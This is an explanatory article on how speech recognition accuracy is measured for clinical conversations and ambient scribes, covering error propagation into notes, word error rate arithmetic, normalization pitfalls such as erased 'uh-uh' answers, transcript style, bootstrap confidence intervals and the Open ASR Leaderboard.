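# Measuring speech recognition accuracy on clinical conversations, across accents and languages

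## Speech recognition in the consulting room

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns speech into text. Doctors have used it to dictate notes for years. More recently, vendors have combined it with large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to draft medical notes from whole conversations between clinicians and patients. A note is unlikely to be accurate if the transcript is wrong, and transcription accuracy is harder to measure than the single percentage in a sales brochure suggests.

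In dictation, a single clinician speaks to the software, usually close to the microphone and in sentences composed for the record, and reads the text soon afterwards. An ambient scribe records the people in a consultation talking to each other, transcribes the conversation and drafts the clinical note from the transcript. A telephone agent asks a patient questions over the phone, converts each answer to text and uses that text to choose the next question.

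The effect of a recognition error depends on the setting. A clinician who dictates has just composed the sentence and can see at once that a word is wrong. With an ambient scribe, the clinician hears the patient's answer but reads a condensed version later, perhaps after seeing several other patients. With a telephone agent, no clinician hears the answer, and one misrecognized "no" can change the course of the call.

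Conversation is also much harder to transcribe than dictation. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) cites word error rates (roughly, the share of words a system gets wrong) from 0.1% in controlled dictation to over 50% in conversations among several speakers. The paper itself reviews 32 studies published between 2008 and 2025, so some of the systems it covers are old. It also mixes up two measures, listing 71% for emergency department notes among its word error rates when its introduction gives 71% as the share of notes with at least one error, which is far less alarming.

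### How many clinicians use it

Ambient scribes are now common in American hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 non-federal acute care hospitals and estimated that 73% used AI to document clinical encounters, a higher share than for any other use the survey listed. That figure counts hospitals, and a hospital could answer yes if only one clinic had the tool. In the same survey, 32% of hospitals had patient-facing chatbots, but the survey did not separate voice chatbots from text ones, so it gives no count of telephone agents.

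The share is much lower among individual doctors. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of US physicians reported using AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, a category broader than ambient scribes. Doximity, an online network for American doctors that has its own AI tools, found that 29% of respondents used AI for voice-based documentation in a survey that ended in January 2026, up from 20% the previous spring. Doximity warns that its sample may not represent all physicians.

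*Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% of 1,003 general practitioners (GPs) in Britain were using an ambient scribe in August 2025. By September 2026, about 40% of GPs had used one, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*. Much of that increase is probably real, since another 39% in the earlier survey intended to start soon, but the later figure would also include GPs who had tried a scribe and stopped.

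### From a spoken sentence to a signed note

Suppose a doctor asks about a patient's heart tablets, and the patient answers, "I stopped the metoprolol on Tuesday, and no, no chest pain since." *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes an arrangement in which a microphone captures the consultation, ASR transcribes it, and an LLM drafts a structured note that the clinician reviews and signs. Any of these steps can introduce an error into the record of the patient's answer.

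The microphone may be in a phone, as in the typical visit that Good Morning America describes. If the patient turns away to roll up a sleeve, or somebody drags a chair, the drug name may be recorded as a few blurred syllables. No later step can recover the missing sound, and software can only fill the gap with something plausible.

The ASR system then produces the words. It may replace "metoprolol" with another drug, change "stopped" to "started", or drop the "no". An ambient scribe usually also performs diarization, which means working out who said what. A mistake there can attribute the patient's "I stopped the metoprolol" to the doctor, making it look like a medical decision. Someone could still catch all of these errors at this point by comparing the transcript with the recording, but probably few clinics have the time.

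Next the LLM turns the transcript into a note, commonly under the headings Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan. The patient's sentence might become "Self-discontinued metoprolol; denies chest pain." The LLM also selects what to include. In the Good Morning America account, the scribe leaves out small talk but keeps a relative's recent cancer diagnosis. This step can introduce new errors. The note may omit that the patient stopped metoprolol, or the plan may read "continue metoprolol" because that wording is so common in plans.

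*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) argues that the transcript effectively determines the quality of the note, since the LLM has little else to work from, and that errors compound from one stage to the next. *Beyond WER* (2026) shows this by running the same consultation through the same ASR system and LLM twice, once with clean audio and once with added noise, so that any difference between the two notes comes from the sound. In one example, a patient describes a dull ache in the right ankle. The noisy version's transcript continues with a question about blood in the stool and a statement that the patient takes metformin, a diabetes drug. Nobody said either thing, but an LLM that receives the transcript has nothing to indicate that they are false, so a false symptom and prescription end up in the patient's note.

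The accuracy of the note also depends on the LLM that writes it from the transcript. The LLM can correct a garbled drug name, but it can also introduce errors when the transcript is perfect. It is often impossible to tell from the finished note alone which stage failed. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) describes an English patient who read in a note that they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The test result had read "null demyelination", and the scribe had lost the first word. The ASR system may have missed it, or the LLM may have removed it. Anyone trying to fix or compare products needs to know which happened, though it makes no difference to the patient.

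The last step is the clinician's review. NHS England requires users of ambient scribes to check the notes before adding them to a patient's record, and holds them responsible for what they add. In practice, the clinician checks a well-written note against memory. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports several cases in which a patient noticed an error that the professional had missed. One of these patients, a healthcare worker, found a misdiagnosis in their own summary. These cases come from 44 stories that people volunteered, so they show that errors get past review but not how often.

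Other evidence on frequency is patchy. Of the 141 scribe users in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 32% encountered errors often or always, but 55% rated the output better than their standard notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed comments that American clinicians left in the app of one scribe, Abridge, and classified 72 under medication errors, including misspelled drug names, wrong doses and invented details. Both sources can count only errors that a clinician caught. *One note in three* (2026) looked for uncaught errors in notes from three commercial scribes and found a verified failure in about a third of the notes, although a panel of AI models did the verifying and the count covers failures from any stage, not only speech recognition.

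### How the software produces text

Many current ASR systems consist of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The best known is OpenAI's Whisper. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (Alabbad and Alhoshan, 2026) found Whisper in just over half of the 19 studies it reviewed.

Software first cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice carries at each pitch. The encoder converts these measurements into lists of numbers that represent each stretch of sound in the light of the sounds around it. The decoder then writes the text one piece at a time, a piece being a word or part of a word. For every position it calculates how probable each possible next piece is, given the encoded sound and the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence made of the pieces w₁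 to wₙ:

P(text | sound) = P(w₁ | sound) × P(w₂ | w₁, sound) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, sound)

The system outputs the text that scores highest, or the best it can find without trying every possibility.

Each factor depends on the preceding words as well as on the sound, so the decoder uses what it has learned about likely wording. OpenAI's Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of audio. This knowledge usually helps, because it lets a system produce "chest pain" from a mumble. But a muffled word could equally well be "hypertension" (high blood pressure) or "hypotension" (low blood pressure). If "hypertension" is ten times as common in similar sentences, an ideal decoder gives it a probability of ten elevenths and writes it, even when the patient has low blood pressure.

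Speech recognition errors are hard to spot because they usually look like ordinary text. A human typist who cannot make out a word may leave a gap or a question mark. A decoder ordinarily writes the most likely words without marking which ones are uncertain, so its errors tend to be real words in grammatical sentences. At the extreme, it produces hallucinations, which are fluent passages that correspond to nothing anyone said. The LLM that drafts the note then smooths the prose further, leaving very little garbled text for a reader to notice.

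### What makes a consultation hard to transcribe

A dictating doctor controls the microphone, whereas a patient may sit two metres from it, lie on a couch or speak through a mask. Atiku and colleagues cite a study in which the type of microphone made no measurable difference, but that finding concerns the device, not its position. People also interrupt and talk over one another, and relatives join in. The GPs in *Ambient AI in primary care* encountered errors most often in consultations with several speakers (38%), followed by complex histories (35%) and encounters in languages other than English (31%).

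Short answers are especially hard to recognize because they give the decoder little context. Yet a sound such as "mm-hm" or "uh-uh" may be a patient's entire answer to a question about allergies. Atiku and colleagues cite tests in which Google and Amazon systems got more than 90% of such sounds wrong, mostly by deleting or distorting them.

Drug names are long, but they are still hard to recognize because they are rare in everyday speech and many resemble one another. In the studies under review, speech recognition systems almost never correctly transcribed "metoprolol succinate", the full name of a common form of the tablet in the example above.

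Illness can also make speech harder to recognize, so the patients with the most to report may well get the worst transcripts. A stroke or Parkinson's disease can slur speech, and breathlessness breaks up sentences. In dysarthria, damage to the nervous system weakens control of the muscles used for speaking. Alabbad and Alhoshan conclude from earlier work on the condition that general-purpose ASR needs dedicated adaptation before it serves these speakers reliably.

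### Accent, dialect and language

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, and everyone has one, whether it comes from a region, a social class or another mother tongue. A dialect also differs in vocabulary and grammar. An Irish patient who says "I'm after taking my tablets" has just taken them, but an LLM trained mostly on other kinds of English, or a doctor from elsewhere, could mistake this for a request. An accent changes the sound that reaches the encoder, and a dialect also changes which word sequences the decoder should treat as likely.

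The line between a dialect and a separate language depends partly on politics and writing. Speakers of everyday Hindi and Urdu largely understand each other but use different scripts, which matters for ASR because its output is text. Accuracy in one language is weak evidence of accuracy in another, since a system may have been trained on many recordings of the first and very few of the second. Some patients switch between two languages within a sentence.

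Patients told Healthwatch England they feared that transcription would be worse for people with a regional accent, a communication difference or English as a second language. Testing whether it is worse requires recordings of people from these groups.

### What a buyer has to find out

In England, at least, no regulator answers these questions for the buyer. The Next Web counts 27 scribes in use there, and the medicines and devices regulator has not classified them as medical devices, so they do not need the testing that a device would need before deployment. The health service published a list of 19 suppliers in January 2026, but *AI in NHS care* (Healthwatch North Yorkshire, 2026) reports that those suppliers had certified themselves.

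Even the vocabulary needs care. Healthwatch England uses "ambient voice technology" as another name for the whole scribe, while *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* reserves it for the microphones and software that detect and separate voices. Someone choosing a product, or judging one already in use, needs answers to questions like these:

- Does the accuracy figure describe the transcript or the finished note?
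- How did the vendor calculate it? Who made the transcript that served as the correct version, and what happened to numbers, punctuation and "um" before the counting began?
- If the figure comes from a public leaderboard, what kind of speech was in the recordings, and could the developer have fitted the system to them?
- Has anyone tested the product on real consultations, with the microphones and the noise of an actual clinic?
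- How many of the remaining errors involved a drug, a dose, a diagnosis or a "no"?
- Does the accuracy hold for the accents, languages and speech impairments of the patients who attend this clinic? An overall average can conceal a group for whom the system barely works.
- Can the clinician play back the audio behind a doubtful line, or is there only memory to go on?

A scribe's accuracy should also be compared with that of the notes it would replace. Healthwatch England could not establish whether scribes' summaries contain more or fewer inaccuracies than those clinicians write themselves. A department whose doctors type their notes from memory at the end of a shift might reasonably accept an error rate that a department with careful records would refuse.

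## Calculating a word error rate

The word error rate (WER) compares a system's output with a reference transcript, a human-made transcript that the scorer treats as correct:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D the number of deletions (missing words) and I the number of insertions (extra words). N is the number of words in the reference transcript.

Suppose a patient says "no I stopped taking the Celexa two weeks ago", which is nine words, and two systems transcribe it:

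| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | no | I | stopped | taking | the | Celexa | two | weeks | ago |
| Output 1 | **now** | I | stopped | taking | **–** | **Celebrex** | two | weeks | ago |
| Output 2 | no | **–** | stopped | taking | **–** | Celexa | two | weeks | **back** |

Output 1 has two substitutions and one deletion, and output 2 has one substitution and two deletions. The formula gives every word the same weight, so both score 33%, with three errors in nine words. But output 2 keeps the patient's meaning, while output 1 loses the "no" and replaces an antidepressant with Celebrex, a painkiller. A medical-term error rate, which counts only listed medical words, would give the two outputs different scores.

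### Lining up the words

Before counting errors, the scoring software aligns the output words with the reference words in the way that gives the fewest errors. Comparing them position by position would overcount errors, because the missing "I" in output 2 shifts every word after it and would make eight of the nine words look wrong.

It does this by filling in a grid. The cell E(i, j) holds the smallest number of edits that turns the first i words of the reference into the first j words of the output. Each cell is the smallest of three numbers:

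- E(i−1, j−1), plus 1 if the two words differ (a match or a substitution)
- E(i−1, j) + 1 (a deletion)
- E(i, j−1) + 1 (an insertion)

Here is the grid for the middle of output 1, with the reference running down and the output running across:

| | (start) | taking | Celebrex | two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| taking | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| the | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Celexa | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
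| two | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the answer, two errors. Tracing the choices back from that cell gives the alignment, and here two alignments have the same number of errors. The software can count "the" as deleted and "Celebrex" as a substitution for "Celexa", or count "Celebrex" as a substitution for "the" and "Celexa" as deleted. The WER is the same either way, but a list of the misrecognized words would differ.

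### Scores above 100%

A WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions has no limit. If a patient says "no" and the system writes "thank you for watching", it makes one substitution and three insertions against one reference word, so the WER is 400%. In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study that used ASR to judge speech-enhancement software, Whisper sometimes repeated itself in a loop, and its word accuracy (100% minus the WER) fell as low as −2061%, which is a WER of 2161%.

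### Pooling or averaging

A test set usually contains many recordings, and there are two ways to calculate a WER for the whole set. The formula in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (Liu and Peng, 2019) adds up the errors from all the recordings and divides by the total number of reference words. The alternative is to calculate a WER for each recording and take the average.

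Suppose a system makes 100 errors in a consultation of 2,000 words and 60 errors in one of 200 words. The pooled WER is 160/2,200, or 7.3%. The separate rates are 5% and 30%, which average 17.5%. Pooling measures how much of the text is wrong, but long consultations dominate the result. Averaging gives each consultation equal weight, so it better reveals poor performance on short ones. A vendor could honestly report either number if it says which method it used.

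Averaging the error rates of single utterances is riskier, because a one-word answer then counts as much as a long medical history, and one hallucination such as "thank you for watching" can outweigh dozens of good transcriptions.

### What Whisper's normalizer does

A scoring program counts "Dr." and "doctor" as different words, so testers normalize both texts before alignment, which means rewriting them to one convention. For English, the most common tool is the normalizer that OpenAI (2022) published with Whisper. The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking described in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), uses a process that closely follows it. For other languages, Whisper's package does only basic clean-up. If a script has no spaces between words, testers often calculate a character error rate instead of a word error rate.

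The English code first converts everything to lower case. It then applies twelve rules, which WhisperNormalizer, a separate package of the same code, lists in its documentation:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Delete anything in square brackets | "[coughs] no" → "no" |
| 2. Delete anything in parentheses | "(laughs) no" → "no" |
| 3. Delete "hmm", "mm", "mhm", "mmm", "uh" and "um" | "um no" → "no" |
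| 4. Delete spaces before an apostrophe | "I 'm" → "I'm" |
| 5. Expand contractions and some titles | "can't" → "can not"; "Dr" → "doctor" |
| 6. Delete commas between digits | "1,000" → "1000" |
| 7. Delete full stops that no digit follows | "a.m." → "a m" |
| 8. Remove accents and turn most other symbols into spaces | "follow-up" → "follow up" |
| 9. Write numbers and amounts of money in digits | "five hundred" → "500" |
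| 10. Convert British spellings to American ones | "accessorise" → "accessorize" |
| 11. Delete leftover currency and percent signs | a stray "%" disappears |
| 12. Reduce repeated spaces to one | |

Most of these rules are harmless because they change both texts in the same way. A rule can cause errors when it matches one way of writing something but not another. Rule 5 matches only straight apostrophes. In the documentation's test output, "don’t" with a curly apostrophe becomes "don t", while the straight version becomes "do not". If the reference uses one kind and the system uses the other, every correctly transcribed "don't" counts as two errors.

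Correctly transcribed numbers can also count as errors after normalization. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) shows that "It's twelve twenty-five" becomes "it is 1225" while "It's 12:25" becomes "it is 12 25", so a perfect transcription gets two errors in three words. By the same rules, a blood pressure of "one twenty over eighty" becomes "120 over 80", but "120/80" becomes "120 80", so the missing "over" counts as an error. Behling (2026) notes in *MedWER*, a scoring protocol for medical speech, that "500 mg" and "500 milligrams" still differ by one error after normalization. These false errors could add up in a consultation that mentions many doses.

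### How a patient's "uh-uh" disappears

Rule 3 deletes its six fillers wherever they appear as whole words, and the code treats a hyphen as the edge of a word. The patient's "uh-uh", meaning no, therefore loses both halves, and rule 8 removes the hyphen. The same thing happens to several other short answers:

| Patient's answer | Usual meaning | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| uh-uh | no | nothing |
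| mm-mm | no | nothing |
| mm-hmm | yes | nothing |
| mhm | yes | nothing |
| uh-huh | yes | "huh" |
| mm-hm | yes | "hm" |

So if a doctor asks about allergies and the patient answers "uh-uh", a system that omits the answer isn't charged with an error. Worse, a system can write "uh-uh" where the patient said "mm-hmm", turning a yes into a no, and the scorer will compare two empty texts and find no error. If the system writes "uh-huh" for "uh-uh", the scorer counts one insertion, because "huh" isn't removed. Hesitations outside the list, such as "er" and "erm", count as ordinary words.

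When software scores each utterance separately, normalization can remove an entire utterance from the test. Behling's protocol uses Whisper's normalizer unchanged and skips any utterance whose reference is empty after normalization, on the assumption that it contained no speech. An utterance consisting only of "uh-uh" would be left empty and skipped, whatever the system had transcribed.

"Mm" is also the abbreviation for millimetre, as Kacprzak and Fraś point out. If normalisation deletes "mm" as a filler word, a reference that reads "a 5 mm nodule" becomes "a 5 nodule", and the system could leave out the unit without raising its word error rate.

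Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam (2026), in *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification*, measured how deleting fillers affects software that labels what each utterance does, such as asking or acknowledging. Deleting the words on one of their filler lists, which was broader than Whisper's and included "uh-huh" and "huh", left 38 of 50 acknowledgements in a set of call-centre dialogues with no words. Deleting only "um", "uh" and "erm" emptied none of them, but it reduced "uh - huh" to "huh" in some telephone transcripts.

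A tester can avoid the problem by replacing these answers with made-up words, such as "soundyes" and "soundno", in both texts before normalization, so that they count like any other word. Without such a step, a WER calculated with Whisper's normalizer does not measure whether a system gets these answers right.

### How far normalization moves the score

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. They found that normalization lowered WER by up to 50% on several datasets, usually because of a quirk in the dataset, such as a space inside every contraction. They built the normalizer by looking for harmless differences that had raised Whisper's WER, and they warned that it might suit Whisper's style better than other systems'.

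Normalization can also change which system has the lowest WER. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) scored the same transcripts of pilots' speech with several normalizers. On raw text, Whisper's large model had a lower WER than its turbo model (68.5% versus 70.2%), but with the English normalizer, the turbo model had the lower WER (48.9% versus 52.1%).

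Kacprzak and Fraś found a similar reversal caused only by how numbers were written. They ran Whisper on English speeches from the European Parliament, once normally and once with a prompt that encouraged it to write numbers as words. Against references with numbers in words, the prompted version had a slightly lower word error rate, 8.38% compared with 8.46%. When they converted the numbers in both texts to digits, the unprompted version had the lower rate, 7.87% compared with 8.36%, so the prompt had actually made the transcription slightly worse.

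Fixed rules also miss many harmless differences, even "okay" against "OK". Li and Ray (2026), in *mu-bench*, tried an LLM as the normalizer on phone calls in five languages, showing it the reference so that it could rewrite each output in the same style. Of 20,357 outputs that differed from the reference as written, Whisper's normalizer made 23% match and the LLM 49%. But of 263 outputs with errors that human raters had called significant, the LLM also made 12 match, which hid the errors. In medicine, the extra matches aren't worth it if one of the hidden errors is a drug name.

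### When human transcribers disagree

A reference transcript is one person's or one team's version of a recording. A verbatim transcript keeps every "um", repetition and false start, while a tidied one leaves them out. Both can be correct, but a system whose style matches the reference will score better.

Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, compared four human transcripts of the same ten hours of interviews in African American English. Linguists made one, and the team ordered three verbatim transcripts from transcription companies. When the team scored one transcript against another as if it were a system's output, the WER ranged from about 10%, for two transcripts from the same company that followed the same style guide, to 20%. The WER of an ASR system changed by about five percentage points depending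 on which transcript served as the reference.

Some of those differences are real mishearings or typing errors. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (*Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, 2026) isolated the effect of style by comparing verbatim and tidied references that contained the same content words. The two versions differed by 3.7% on TED talks and 12.1% on recorded meetings, which are closer to a consultation. On the TED talks, Whisper missed 3.8% of content words whichever reference was used, but its WER was 5.7% with one and 7.3% with the other.

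McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, show what this does to a comparison of products. They work at Rev, a company that sells both human and automatic transcription, and they obtained a verbatim and a tidied transcript of 16 podcast episodes. They then scored each system against each transcript, and finally against a combined reference that accepted either wording wherever the two differed:

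| System | WER, verbatim reference | WER, tidied reference | WER, either wording accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11.2% | 9.6% | 5.5% |
| Rev, verbatim setting | 8.0% | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| Rev, tidied setting | 12.5% | 7.1% | 5.2% |

Rev's verbatim setting beats OpenAI by three points when scored against the verbatim reference, loses by almost three against the tidied one, and is practically level when either wording counts as correct. Rev's transcribers made the references, which probably helped its systems a little, as McNamara and colleagues acknowledge.

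Normalization removes only part of this effect. Applying Whisper's rules and also deleting fillers, stutters, repeated words and phrases such as "you know" from both texts lowered OpenAI's WER on the verbatim reference from 11.2% to 9.2%, still far above 5.5%. A buyer should be wary of comparing two vendors' WERs unless both come from the same reference transcripts, because a difference in transcript style could easily account for a lead of two or three points.

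### Putting a confidence interval on the score

A WER also depends on which recordings are in the test. McNamara and colleagues tested NVIDIA's Canary on ten hours of company earnings calls. A long hallucination in one file, which their alignment software handled badly, raised Canary's WER from 6.7% to 15.7%.

The bootstrap is a way to estimate this uncertainty from the recordings already in hand:

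1. For each recording, write down the number of reference words and the number of errors each system made.
2. Draw recordings at random until there are as many as in the original test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
3. Pool the words and errors in this draw, and calculate each system's WER and the difference between them.
4. Repeat thousands of times, sort the results, and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is a 95% confidence interval.

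Written as a formula, the difference in each draw is the sum of (errors of B − errors of A) divided by the sum of the reference words. Both systems must face the same draw. Here is an invented test with five consultations:

| Consultation | Words | Errors, system A | Errors, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 70 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 150 | 120 |
| 3 | 800 | 120 | 130 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 100 | 70 |
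| 5 | 500 | 100 | 90 |
| All | 5,000 | 550 (11.0%) | 480 (9.6%) |

One draw might be consultations 3, 1, 3, 5 and 2. Together they have 4,600 words, with 570 errors for A (12.4%) and 540 for B (11.7%), a difference of −0.7 points. Five recordings give only 3,125 possible draws, few enough to go through them all. The 95% interval is 8.6% to 15.0% for A's WER and −2.2 to −0.2 points for the difference.

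The test favours B because the interval for the difference excludes zero, even though B's 9.6% lies well inside A's interval. The difference varies less than A's error rate because a hard consultation raises both systems' errors. In a real test, five recordings would be far too few to trust either interval.

The draws must consist of whole recordings, even though a test set usually lists thousands of separate utterances. Errors within a recording tend to occur together because its utterances share speakers, a room, a microphone and a subject. A hundred utterances from one mumbling patient therefore contain much less information than a hundred from different patients. Resampling single utterances treats them as independent, which makes the interval too narrow.

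Liu and Peng measured how often confidence intervals from resampling single utterances are too narrow when errors are correlated. They simulated two systems with a known difference in WER and checked how often a 95% interval contained that difference. With strongly correlated errors in blocks of 30 utterances, intervals from resampling single utterances contained it only 41% of the time, compared with 96% for resampling whole blocks. Even with a weak correlation of 0.05, resampling single utterances reached only 78%. They also compared the methods on real meetings, where an improved system beat its predecessor by 1.80 points. Resampling single utterances gave an interval from 1.67 to 1.94, and resampling each speaker's utterances in a meeting as one block gave 1.51 to 2.09.

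Published medical results do not always resample whole conversations. Behling resampled single utterances to calculate an interval of ±0.6 points around a small Whisper model's 19.1% WER. The 3,405 utterances came from only 57 mock consultations, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Li and Ray resampled whole phone calls, 250 in all, and could distinguish 32 of the 36 pairs of systems they compared, using their own measure of errors that change the meaning.

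Resampling whole recordings may not be enough if the same clinician appears in many of them, because one doctor's accent or habit of turning away from the microphone then affects all of those recordings. In that case it is safer to resample clinicians, keeping all of each clinician's consultations together. When the speakers' identities are unknown, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) offers a method that estimates the groups from the data and resamples those.

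## What a public leaderboard score measures

A public leaderboard runs many speech recognition systems on the same recordings and scores them by the same rules, so its figures are easier to compare than those vendors calculate for themselves. The Open ASR Leaderboard belongs to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and dates from September 2023. On 27 March 2026 it covered 86 models from 26 organizations. Of these models, 74 were open, meaning anyone can download and run them, and most of the rest were commercial services used over the internet.

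The leaderboard ranks speech recognition engines, not ambient scribes, so a score is relevant to a scribe only if the buyer knows which engine the scribe uses.

### Three tracks and their recordings

Srivastav and colleagues describe three tracks, each with its own ranking:

- Short English, the main ranking, uses clips of up to about 30 seconds from eight datasets.
- Long English uses recordings of more than 30 seconds from four datasets.
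- The multilingual track covers German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, and consists entirely of people reading aloud.

Hugging Face has since added other material, including a Hindi test set that Bezzam, Banga and colleagues describe in *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*.

The 30-second limit comes from Whisper, which processes 30 seconds of audio at a time. About a third of the open models are derived from Whisper. To transcribe a longer recording, the software running such a model has to split the audio into pieces and join the resulting texts.

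In March 2026, the short English track consisted of these recordings:

| Type of speech | Datasets | Hours of audio | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | LibriSpeech clean, LibriSpeech other | 5.4 and 5.1 | 25% |
| Talks and parliamentary speeches | TED-LIUM, VoxPopuli | 3 and 5 | 25% |
| Company earnings calls | SPGISpeech, Earnings22 | 100 and 5 | 25% |
| Audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube | GigaSpeech | 40 | 12.5% |
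| Meetings | AMI | 9 | 12.5% |

None of the eight datasets is medical, and only AMI consists of recorded in-person meetings. The earnings calls include some unscripted answers, but much of the speech is executives presenting results to investors, which is very different from a patient describing symptoms.

The long English track isn't medical either. Two of its four datasets are earnings calls and one is TED talks. The fourth, CORAAL, contains interviews with African American speakers, which are probably the closest thing to a clinical consultation on the public leaderboard.

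### How a model gets onto the list

To add a model, a developer submits scripts that run it on each dataset and the scores it obtained. The maintainers run the scripts on their own hardware before publishing anything. By March 2026, developers and other volunteers had added 56 models this way.

That check makes scores on the main leaderboard more trustworthy than a figure in a press release. But Hugging Face also has a page for each dataset where developers can post their own unverified scores, as the company explains in *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). A vendor could quote one of these scores and truthfully call it a Hugging Face result.

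### The speed column

The leaderboard measures speed as an inverse real-time factor (RTFx):

RTFx = duration of the audio / time taken to transcribe it

An RTFx of 100 means that an hour of audio takes 36 seconds to transcribe. In March, Whisper Large v3 had an RTFx of 146 on short clips, or about 25 seconds per hour of audio. NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 reached 3,390, or about one second. *Rumble-2-Flash* ('t Hart, 2026) reports an RTFx of over 7,000 for a newer model, or about half a second.

 

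The maintainers ran every open model in the March standings on the same kind of graphics processor, with up to 64 clips at once. This makes the models' speeds comparable, but they could be far slower on a clinic's own computer. The standings give no speed score for commercial services, and upload times can distort speed comparisons with them, according to The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models*.

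Transcription speed hardly matters for an ambient scribe. The slowest model in the published long English results, NVIDIA's Canary Qwen 2.5B, had an RTFx of 16, so it would transcribe a 20-minute consultation in about 75 seconds. A telephone agent needs text moments after the patient stops speaking, and RTFx doesn't measure that delay.

### What the average hides

The leaderboard ranks models by a macro-average, which is the plain mean of the scores on the separate datasets:

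average WER = (WER₁ + WER₂ + … + WERₖ) / k

Every dataset counts equally toward the score, so the 3 hours of TED talks affect it as much as the 100 hours of SPGISpeech. If the maintainers pooled all the audio, SPGISpeech would make up 58% of it. Equal weighting keeps one huge dataset from dominating the ranking, but it doesn't make the test audio representative of clinical conversations.

Suppose a leaderboard has only two datasets:

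| | Audiobooks | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 12% | 7.0% |
| Model B | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |

Model A ranks first, but model B is better on conversation. If meetings had a weight of w instead of one half, A's average error rate would be (2 + 10w)% and B's would be (5 + 5w)%, so B would rank first whenever meetings made up more than 60% of the average. On the short English track, the meeting dataset AMI makes up 12.5% of the average, so halving a model's error rate on it from 8% to 4% would improve the average by only half a point.

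Something similar happens with real models. OpenMOSS's *MOSS Transcribe preview 2B* reports an average of 4.87% for that model over seven datasets. Cohere's published scores for Transcribe on the same seven average 5.84%, almost a point worse. Yet Cohere's model is slightly better on AMI, with 8.13% against 8.37%. The MOSS model's lead comes from the two sets of earnings calls and GigaSpeech.

### The standings

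These are some of the results of 27 March 2026, for systems that appear in both English tables:

| System | Open? | Short English | Long English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Yes | 5.42% | 9.73% |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | Yes | 5.63% | 11.2% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | No | 5.83% | 7.32% |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | No | 6.21% | 8.34% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | Yes | 6.32% | 10.7% |
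| Speechmatics Enhanced | No | 6.91% | 8.80% |
| RevAI Fusion | No | 7.12% | 9.54% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Yes | 7.44% | 11.2% |

On the short English track, Cohere had the lowest average word error rate, 5.42%. Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 came tenth with 6.05%, about six more errors per thousand words. ElevenLabs had the lowest average on the long English track, 7.32%.

Codesota's *Word error rate, ranked* shows that by 22 May, IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B ranked first on the short track with a word error rate of 5.33%, and only 0.14 points separated the top four. The latest standings are from December. In *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (2026), Faisal reports 4.39% for Cohere's new model, ranking it first among open models and third overall, behind two commercial services.

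Faisal also gives the old Cohere model a score of 6.26%, up from 5.42% in March. The model presumably hadn't become worse, so the test must have changed. One known change, noted by OpenMOSS, is that the leaderboard's run no longer includes TED-LIUM, an easy dataset. Removing it from Cohere's March scores raises the average to 5.84%, which accounts for half of the increase.

Error rates rose even more on the long track. Srivastav and colleagues reported 6.43% for Whisper Large v3 in November 2025, but four months later the leaderboard listed it at 11.2%. RevAI Fusion went from 5.04% to 9.54%. The leaderboard added the CORAAL interviews in between, which is the most likely explanation. A vendor's leaderboard score therefore means little without its date and the list of datasets used.

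### Short clips and long recordings

In late 2025, open models held the top five places on short clips, and The Decoder reported that the best commercial system was sixth. But Zoom's commercial Scribe v1 was second in March, 0.05 points behind Cohere, and by December commercial services held the top two places.

Nobody has established why open models led. One plausible reason is that the short datasets are public, so open-model developers could choose training data that resembled them. Commercial developers could have done the same, but may have cared more about their customers' recordings.

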